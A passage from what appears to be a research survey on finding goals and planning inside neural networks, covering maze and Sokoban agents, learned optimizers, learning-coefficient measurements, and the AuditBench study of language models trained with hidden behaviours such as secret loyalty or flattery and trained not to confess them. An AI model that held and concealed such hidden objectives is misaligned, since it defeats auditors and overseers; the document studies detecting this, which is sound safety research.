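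5. The absence test: the structure is missing from a competent system that lacks the goal. A network trained only to report the position of the cheese has to process the same grid, and may do it very well, but it pursues nothing. If the proposed sign of cheese-seeking appears there too, it is probably a sign of locating cheese. A corner-seeking mouse makes another good comparison, because at alpha = 0 it earns the same perfect score as a cheese-seeking one.

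## How goals and search have been located by looking inside networks

Researchers have also looked for goals inside networks without using singular learning theory. Most of them study activations, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an input. They look for activations that match something in the task, such as the position of the cheese, and then change them to see whether the agent behaves differently. In the best cases, they can tell where an agent is heading before it moves and send it somewhere else. A measurement of the loss around a network's weights would have to do about as well to be convincing evidence of a goal.

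### What it takes to find a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights for those with low loss. If the network it produces also runs a search, with an objective of its own, that network is a learned optimizer. Papers often call this a "mesa-optimizer", after a Greek word for "below", and call its objective the "mesa-objective".

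Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioural objective", the objective that an observer with perfect information about the behaviour would infer. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, in the trivial sense that some function rewards exactly what it does. The mesa-objective matters because it should determine what the network does outside training, for example when the cheese is no longer in the corner.

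Researchers can find parts of a learned optimizer without finding the whole. For the gridworld mouse, the parts would look like this:

| What researchers might find | What it would be in the mouse | A program that goes this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| A target | The position of the cheese | A rule that compares positions and moves one step closer |
| A plan | The moves the mouse will make later on | A table that lists a complete route for every state |
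| A search procedure | Several possible routes, of which one wins | A program that grows routes outwards from the cheese and takes the one that reaches the mouse first |
| An objective | A score that ranks the routes | A planner that scores each route by whether it ends at the cheese |

Only the planner in the last row clearly meets the 2019 definition. The program that grows routes from the cheese is harder to classify. It generates several routes, chooses one and reliably gets the cheese, but its preference for cheese is built into where the routes start rather than into a separate score that someone could read or replace.

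Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. So a network might pass all five tests for a goal without being a learned optimizer.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained agent. Their network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. It has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Its output is a stack of grids called channels, each a rough map of where some feature appears.

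They first studied the network's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the "decision square" where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length. They concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, and that being visually close to the cheese makes it more likely to pursue the cheese.

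Next they looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. They moved the cheese around and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the positive activations followed the cheese.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the position of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry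 other information that affects the agent's moves.

Then they changed a single activation. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, tried every open square as a target, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight there, so that long paths wouldn't automatically score lower. In 13 by 13 mazes, this came to 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found, which is why they call its goals redundant and distributed.

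They also used activation steering. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

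Mini and colleagues found a target, but it is less clear that they found a goal, because their edits may only have changed the network's information about where the cheese is. They reported that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving cheese at that location. The channels also don't determine which outcome the agent pursues. When the researchers copied in values from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

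The study therefore passes the redirection test only in part, and it doesn't pass the outcome test. The result on persistence is mixed because the agent pursued cheese in most, but not all, of the mazes that were unlike those in its training. The agent can adapt its route to the walls of a new maze, but the study doesn't connect the 11 channels to that ability. The study didn't include the absence test.

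### Reading plans in Sokoban

The 11 channels show where the cheese is, but not how the agent will get there. Researchers looked for evidence of plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

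In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well without any built-in model of how the game works. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times before each move and keep a memory between runs. The network solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but a network that relied on complicated habits instead might also do better with more time.

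Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind and looked for its plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations without changing the network. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also answer "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the picture of the level instead of the activations did far worse.

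Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a route led to a dead end and the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra runs of the layers. After inspecting examples, they judged that the process resembled a bidirectional search.

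To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran it on 200 levels where the agent had two ways to walk and 200 where it had two ways to push a box, and compared the results with those of random vectors of similar size.

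| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied a lot between draws, with standard deviations as high as 38 percentage points, but their averages were always well below those for the probe vectors.

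The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar experiments on their own DRC network, using a standard set of difficult levels. Their probes for the boxes predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited the activations to change what each probe predicted, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. In the table below, F1 measures a probe's accuracy out of 100 by combining the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds.

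| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Which way each box will go | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the agent will go | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of the four probes predicted the agent's future fairly well, but editing the activations they used had little effect on that future. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses what the probe finds. The target probe, the one closest to a goal, did worst on both measures.

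The 49.3 per cent figure may understate the influence of the box plans, because many of the failed edits called for a push that would have made the level unsolvable, and the agent tended not to make such pushes. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could send the box in any of the other directions without an obvious deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. When they stopped interfering, the network usually made a better plan and followed it. One would expect this from an agent that aims to solve the puzzle rather than to carry out a fixed series of moves.

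The same study explains why extra time helps. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, with F1 rising by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to delay until its plan is ready.

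Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not perform explicit search, by which they mean picking the plan with the highest value. They could not find an activation pattern that represented the value of each plan. The extra time needed to solve a level was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

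### How the network builds a plan

A year later, much of the same team worked out how the network builds its plans (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They no longer needed probes, because they could read the routes directly from individual channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels in the network's three layers as path channels.

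They checked this by setting the stored values of the path channels to zero, so that those channels could not carry a plan from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Zeroing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, while zeroing 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with a best-case 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. Edits to the channels that track the agent's own route succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe.

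By examining the weights between these channels, they reconstructed the procedure:

1. The network starts short pieces of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Weights between the path channels extend each piece square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue straight ahead, and turn when the way is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
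4. Where two routes would take a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally the network quickly settles on one route, but when they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

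Taufeeque and colleagues say this answers the question of whether learned optimizers that act as agents exist. In their view, the network has a planning process and a learned value function, because the strength of an activation indicates how much the network favours the piece of route it represents. The 2024 study may have failed to find the values of plans because the same activations represent both a route and its value, so there was no separate value to find.

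Unlike a normal value function, the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step and so makes longer routes worth less. The network tends to choose whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They regard it as a harmless mismatch between the learned objective and the training reward.

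The network therefore resembles the program that grows routes outwards from the cheese. It generates competing routes and selects among them, which is good evidence of search. Whether it explicitly represents an objective depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly". A more convincing demonstration that it does would change the objective without changing the search, for example by making the network push boxes onto a different kind of square with the same skill. The edits described above changed only the route or the next move.

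The claim that the network has plans, taken only that far, does well on the five tests. The path channels show where boxes will go before they move, which satisfies the outcome test. Bush and colleagues' edits satisfy the redirection test because they sent the agent by another route and it still solved the level. The procedure also works on boards much larger than those in training, which is good evidence of persistence. For adaptation, Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear.

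The absence test is harder to satisfy. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their network throughout early training and found that extra time began to help reliably only once their probes could read the plans well. This links the representations to planning, but the early copies also played badly, and the test requires a competent network that doesn't plan.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how hard such evidence is to obtain. Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question. They withheld the original findings and cut off web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. The agents were good at finding representations with probes, but worse at using those representations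 to steer the network or explain how it plans, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The results support the original work but are not fully independent of it, because Chung worked on both papers and the AI models may have encountered the 2025 paper in training.

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported that the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, carry information about moves later in the game, which is a sign of look-ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that the study didn't investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Search also requires more than looking ahead along one line of play, because it has to compare that line with others.

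### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers knew from the start what the agents in the mazes and Sokoban levels might be pursuing, but the investigator in an alignment audit has to find out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 language models with hidden behaviours for investigators to practise on. It used several methods from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025).

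Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents that described it in reports of fictional tests. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

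The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An automated judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool used a second language model to write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. Two other tools that generated many prompts reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. All three helped mainly with models trained on documents. They helped little or not at all with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess.

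Tools that used the models' activations did less well. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, helped little on any of the models. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the investigator's overall success to 22.3 per cent. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator used the tool too rarely, lost the evidence among irrelevant results or failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

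AuditBench suits the outcome test because the investigator doesn't know the answer in advance. A researcher could test whether the geometry of the loss reveals a model's goal by measuring the released models and comparing the results with these success rates. However, not all 14 behaviours are goals. Secret loyalty to a country might be one, but inventing citations is more like a bad habit. Also, the most successful tools work from what a model writes, so a correct guess doesn't identify any structure inside the model on which to run the redirection or absence tests.

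### Looking for a goal in a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies probes to a model doing a task much like the mouse's. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, a text drawing of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open rooms to mazes. The prompt named the goal, so the researchers tested whether the model represents it internally and acts on that representation.

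They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Their best probe, a small neural network, identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly. It found between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals and was poor at locating walls. Even in the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two cells off. In grids of 11 by 11, it got 75.7 per cent of cells right, while a linear probe got only 39.1 per cent. This gap suggests that the model encodes the grid in a complicated way. It also makes the evidence weaker than in Sokoban, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the grid itself instead of reading it from the activations.

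The researchers then treated the reconstructed grid as the model's beliefs and tested whether its moves made sense given those beliefs. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

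A problem with this interpretation is that the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid. The researchers suggest that this is because they had to choose a single cell for the goal when the model's representation was spread over several. When they allowed several candidate cells, the moves fitted the reconstructions better than they fitted the real grid. But allowing more goals also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

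They found less evidence of plans. They used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the model had reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations afterwards. Its accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. At best, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. These results suggest some planning, but they are much weaker than those from the Sokoban network, where researchers could predict most box moves 50 steps ahead.

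In one behavioural experiment, the researchers put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An investigator who had only used a probe to find where the model represented the goal square would not have predicted this. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

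They also tried to redirect the model by replacing some of its activations with ones recorded when the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions in the text where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model chose different moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either in the text containing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this isn't good evidence that they had found the part of the model that directs it to the goal. They say the causal link is still an open question. The absence test hasn't been done either, for example with a model that only has to describe the grid.

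## What a learning coefficient can and cannot distinguish

To train a probe, researchers first have to guess what a network might represent, such as the position of the cheese. Estimating a learning coefficient requires only the trained weights, a loss and some data, which makes it attractive for finding goals that nobody has thought of. But the coefficient is a single number, and many of the differences between networks that matter to us may not affect it.

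### How the estimate works

The estimate works because the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where ε is the permitted excess over the loss at w*. The local posterior multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβε), where ε is now that setting's excess loss. If we ignore the pull towards w*, the excess loss of a sampled setting follows a gamma distribution with an average of λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average by nβ recovers λ:

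λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*) )

We can check the estimate on the loss L = w²/2. The posterior is proportional to exp(−nβw²/2), a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/(nβ). The average of w² equals the variance, so the average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct learning coefficient for a regular model with one weight. For the flatter loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

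The pull towards w*, whose strength is γ, keeps the samples close to it but also lowers the estimate. For the loss h·w²/2, where h is the curvature, the estimate is nβh / (2(nβh + γ)). The table shows values for n = 10,000 examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1.

| Curvature h | True coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.049 |

A weight that only slightly affects the loss therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, although in theory it counts as much as any other weight.

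This may explain an odd result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 data points and expected a learning coefficient of about half the degree. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when he restricted the inputs to a narrower range around zero. The reason may be that high powers of small numbers are tiny. The tenth power of 0.5 is less than a thousandth, so the weight on that power hardly affects the loss and isn't reflected in the estimate. This seems likelier than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials can agree on a restricted range, which would make the model singular. Two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, although two of very high degree could agree on all 500 points.

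The estimator does well where researchers know the right answer. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. Mathematicians have a formula for these networks' coefficients, and the estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million weights. In a small nonlinear network, the estimates agreed almost exactly with a slower and more careful sampling method. Lakkapragada's estimates for two-layer linear networks followed the predicted curve but were about 13 per cent too low.

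At the time of Furman and Lau's paper, nobody had calculated the true coefficient of any deep nonlinear network. The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which researchers can't confirm for a large network. For these reasons, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the exact values they estimate for transformers in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) are accurate. They only expect components with higher estimates to have higher true coefficients.

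### Programs as points on a loss surface

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that the shape of the loss reflects how a program works. It studies Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's rules from a second tape. Murfet and Troiani suppose that the universal machine sometimes misreads a rule. The probabilities of these misreadings then form a continuous space in which each ordinary program is a point, and the loss measures how often misreadings lead to wrong outputs.

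For each possible misreading i and each input x, they define gᵢ(x) as the number of ways that misreading alone can make the output wrong. They prove that the curvature of the loss around a correct program depends, for each pair of misreadings i and j, on the average of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) over the inputs.

Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate rules. No input uses both sets of rules, so the product is zero whenever i is in one set and j is in the other. The table of curvatures then contains blocks of zeros, which show that the program has two separate branches.

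Error correction also lowers the upper bound on a program's learning coefficient. Suppose we allow d kinds of misreading, and the program still gives the right output after any C of them. Murfet and Troiani prove that its learning coefficient is then at most d/(2(C + 1)), compared with the usual limit of d/2. Their main example is a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on strings of one or two letters. It has 30 possible misreadings, 24 of which can't individually cause a wrong output. If we allow only those 24, the coefficient is at most 6 rather than 12.

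Two programs that always give the same output can therefore have different coefficients, and with enough data the Bayesian posterior will favour the one with the lower coefficient. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning is sensitive to how a program computes its answer as well as to the answer. Nobody has a general definition of a program's "internal structure", so they use worked examples to support the wider claim that geometry reflects it.

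This doesn't show that the learning coefficient identifies an algorithm, partly because the coefficient discards most of the geometry. The losses w1² + w2² and w1² + w1·w2 + w2² both have a coefficient of 1, even though the weights interact only in the second, which is the kind of difference that reveals separate branches. Murfet and Troiani also compare two different programs that detect the letter A. When they allow only one particular misreading, both programs have a coefficient of 1/2.

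The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine a machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer in its own table instead of running that part. The geometry would then not reflect any structure in the skipped part. They doubt that a program has a single natural geometry. A neural network's architecture plays a similar role to the machine because it determines what the weights do, so we should expect the same algorithm to have different coefficients in different architectures.

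### Complexity as description length

Another argument links the coefficient to compression. A sender can transmit a dataset in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded using that model. A more precise description takes more bits but reduces the number needed to encode the data. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct such a code, which gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more volume in weight space. With n examples, the best precision is about 1/n, and describing the model at that precision takes about λ·log n. This is the complexity term of the free energy formula, expressed as a message length. At a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

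Researchers compared the theory with practical compression by measuring how far they could compress language models in the Pythia family, which have up to 6.9 billion weights, before each model's loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This is reassuring about the estimates, which can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true coefficients of these models.

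A description length doesn't identify what is being described, since descriptions with very different content can take up the same number of bits. It also depends on the architecture, because the code gives short descriptions to whatever the architecture can express in many ways. A goal that is simple to state in English may therefore need a long description in a given network, and vice versa.

### Telling attention heads apart

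Component learning coefficients give researchers more than one number per network. Wang and colleagues measured them for the attention heads of a small two-layer language model. An attention head determines, at each position in a text, which earlier positions to take information from. The researchers let only one head's weights vary at a time and repeated the measurements throughout training.

They had already sorted the heads by function. Some attend to the previous word or the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The remaining heads mostly memorize "multigrams", common sequences of words that may have gaps in them. When a clustering program grouped the heads in each layer by the curves of their coefficients over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended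 to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower ones tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets, which fits the idea of a description length.

The two induction heads finished training with nearly equal coefficients on general text. When Wang and colleagues measured the coefficients again on computer code, one head's was clearly higher. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head and found the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these passages tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

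This is good evidence that component coefficients respond to function. But the curves alone would have shown only that there were several groups of heads. To learn that one group performs induction, Wang and colleagues looked at where its heads attend and how the model behaves without them. For the mouse, component coefficients might show which layers matter more when the cheese moves, but someone would still have to find out what those layers do.

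### Opposite corners have the same coefficient

To identify the mouse's goal from a coefficient, researchers could measure many mice with known goals, such as the top-left corner or the middle of the grid, and list the value for each goal. The list would work only if different goals had different values, but some pairs of goals must have the same value.

Swapping rows and columns throughout the network of a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner produces a mouse that seeks the bottom-left corner. The network that Elliott and colleagues used has 15 convolutional layers followed by a simple feedforward network. The swap flips the small pattern detectors in each convolutional layer along their diagonal, reorders the feedforward weights to match, and exchanges the output for "up" with the output for "left" and "down" with "right". The new network does on a flipped grid exactly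 what the old one did on the original, and its training task is the old task flipped.

The swap only rearranges the weights, and Lau and colleagues proved an invariance that covers such changes, so the two mice have exactly the same coefficient even though they go to opposite corners. Measuring one layer at a time doesn't distinguish them either, because the swap moves weights only within each layer. The estimates would also agree, apart from sampling noise, because rearranging the weights leaves the distances between weight settings unchanged.

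This argument holds only if the network treats rows and columns alike. Comparing the top-left corner with the top-right requires a mirror image, and whether that is exact depends on how the layers handle the edges of the grid. Suppose a network shrinks the grid using windows three cells wide that move two cells at a time. With a blank cell at each end, it can shrink a row of 13 cells to 7, and 7 to 4, symmetrically. Shrinking 4 to 2 takes only one blank, which must go at one end, so left and right are no longer exact mirror images. Any resulting difference between the coefficients would come from how the network handles edges, not from the mouse's goal.

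If swapping rows and columns is the only exact symmetry, the 121 possible target cells can have at most 66 different coefficients. If all eight rotations and reflections of the square are exact symmetries, they can have at most 21.

Symmetries can also connect good goals with bad ones. Suppose the grid contains both cheese and poison, each with its own input layer, and the environment places them the same way. One mouse trains to reach the cheese and avoid the poison, and the other trains to do the opposite. Swapping the first-layer weights for the two inputs turns one mouse into the other, so they have the same coefficient. A safety test that relied on the coefficient would give the same result for both.

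No symmetry turns "go to the top-left corner" into "go to the cheese, wherever it is", so corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice could have different coefficients. The difficulty in telling these two apart comes from the data.

### Goals and the data behind the coefficient

Because the coefficient depends on the data, at alpha = 0 it reflects only the 120 states with cheese in the corner. Any difference between the coefficients of the two kinds of mouse comes from how each network behaves in those states when its weights shift slightly. A mouse that depends on locating the cheese may or may not be easier to disrupt this way than one that habitually moves up and left.

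The same problem arises for features other than position. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding some runs, such as those where it got stuck in a corner. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so the training loss itself couldn't favour colour over shape or shape over colour.

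If researchers instead measured both mice on data in which the cheese moves around, the corner-seeking mouse would probably not be at a minimum of the regret, since small changes to its weights could improve its score. In that case the coefficient would not be well defined, and the estimate could be negative. The measurement would also be unnecessary, because anyone who can calculate the regret with the cheese moved can already see whether the mouse reaches it.

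### Search and lookup tables

Search might have a typical coefficient even if particular goals don't. A simple model of a lookup table shows how such a value can depend on which states the data cover. The table has one adjustable number for each of the 14,520 states, and the loss grows with the square of the error in every row the data cover. Each covered row then adds 1/2 to the coefficient. At alpha = 0 the data cover only 120 rows, so the coefficient is 60. For any alpha above zero they cover every row, and the coefficient is 7,260. A program with ten adjustable numbers that works in every state has a coefficient of at most 5 in both cases.

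An estimate would rise more gradually. With alpha at 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, a typical state with the cheese away from the corner would be the starting state about 0.007 times on average, so the rows for most of these states would barely affect the estimate.

The coefficient grows differently for the table and the short program as the situations become more varied. Lakkapragada cites some evidence of this in real networks from Panickssery and Vaintrob, who studied networks that had learned to add numbers modulo p (adding them, then taking the remainder after dividing by p). In networks that had found a general method, the estimated coefficient grew in proportion to p. A table of all the sums would need p² rows, which is 2,809 when p is 53.

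Slow growth would be evidence against a table but not evidence of search, because the rule that compares positions would show slow growth too. That rule is a simpler program than a planner, so it would probably have a lower coefficient. But a high coefficient wouldn't identify the planner, since it could equally come from a partial table.

Memorizing gives a higher learning coefficient than computing in some architectures but not in others. It does in Wang and colleagues' attention heads and in the small transformers studied by Carroll and colleagues. But in an informal test that Lakkapragada describes in a footnote, a wide neural network that memorized data from a wave had a lower coefficient than a much smaller model built from sine and cosine functions, because the network had so many ways to vary its weights without changing its output. He didn't publish the full results, and the two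 models had different architectures, but the test shows why a value measured in one architecture can't serve as a standard for another.

Redundancy can also affect the learning coefficient. Murfet and Troiani's result on error correction suggests that two planners could run the same search but have different coefficients because one is better protected against errors.

### When the loss is equal and the coefficients are not

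Proponents can reply that the coefficient can distinguish between networks with the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most of the networks ended with a training loss near zero, but their estimated coefficients differed, and those with lower coefficients classified new images more accurately.

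This reply is correct but incomplete. If two networks have the same loss and different learning coefficients, no smooth relabelling of the weights can turn the loss surface around one into the loss surface around the other. The networks differ in how their outputs depend on their weights, which is a difference in mechanism in at least a weak sense. Scores such as MEG can't detect this difference because they depend only on a policy and its environment.

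However, a difference in coefficients doesn't imply a difference in behaviour, even on new inputs. Suppose a network's output is w1·w2²·x and the correct output is always zero. The settings (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give zero for every possible input, but their coefficients differ. The loss is roughly proportional to w1² near (0, 1), which gives a coefficient of 1/2, and to w2⁴ near (1, 0), which gives 1/4. Similarly, in the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues saw the estimated coefficient drift downwards late in training while the mouse's policy hardly changed.

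Researchers could reasonably try to distinguish between goals they have specified in advance. They could train many corner-seeking and many cheese-seeking mice with the same architecture, confirm their goals by moving the cheese, and measure all of them at alpha = 0, where both kinds have zero regret. If the two sets of coefficients didn't overlap, researchers could use a new mouse's coefficient to identify its kind. This would pass a narrow version of the outcome test, in which researchers label the mice by their behaviour and allow only two answers. The mice would also need similar training histories, because a coefficient that drifts during training could separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to their goals. Wang and colleagues found the whole curve over training more informative than its final value, so the reference mice would be more useful if researchers measured them at every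 stage of training.

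## What training stages reveal about an agent's goal

A learning coefficient describes a network at one moment. Researchers can measure it repeatedly during training to see when it changes. These changes might show when an agent acquires a new goal, even if no single value could identify the goal.

### A proposal to watch networks develop

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) proposed studying how a network's structure forms during training. The proposal followed a meeting between researchers in singular learning theory and AI alignment. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from an embryo. The working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in sudden changes to make those changes a good way to organize the research.

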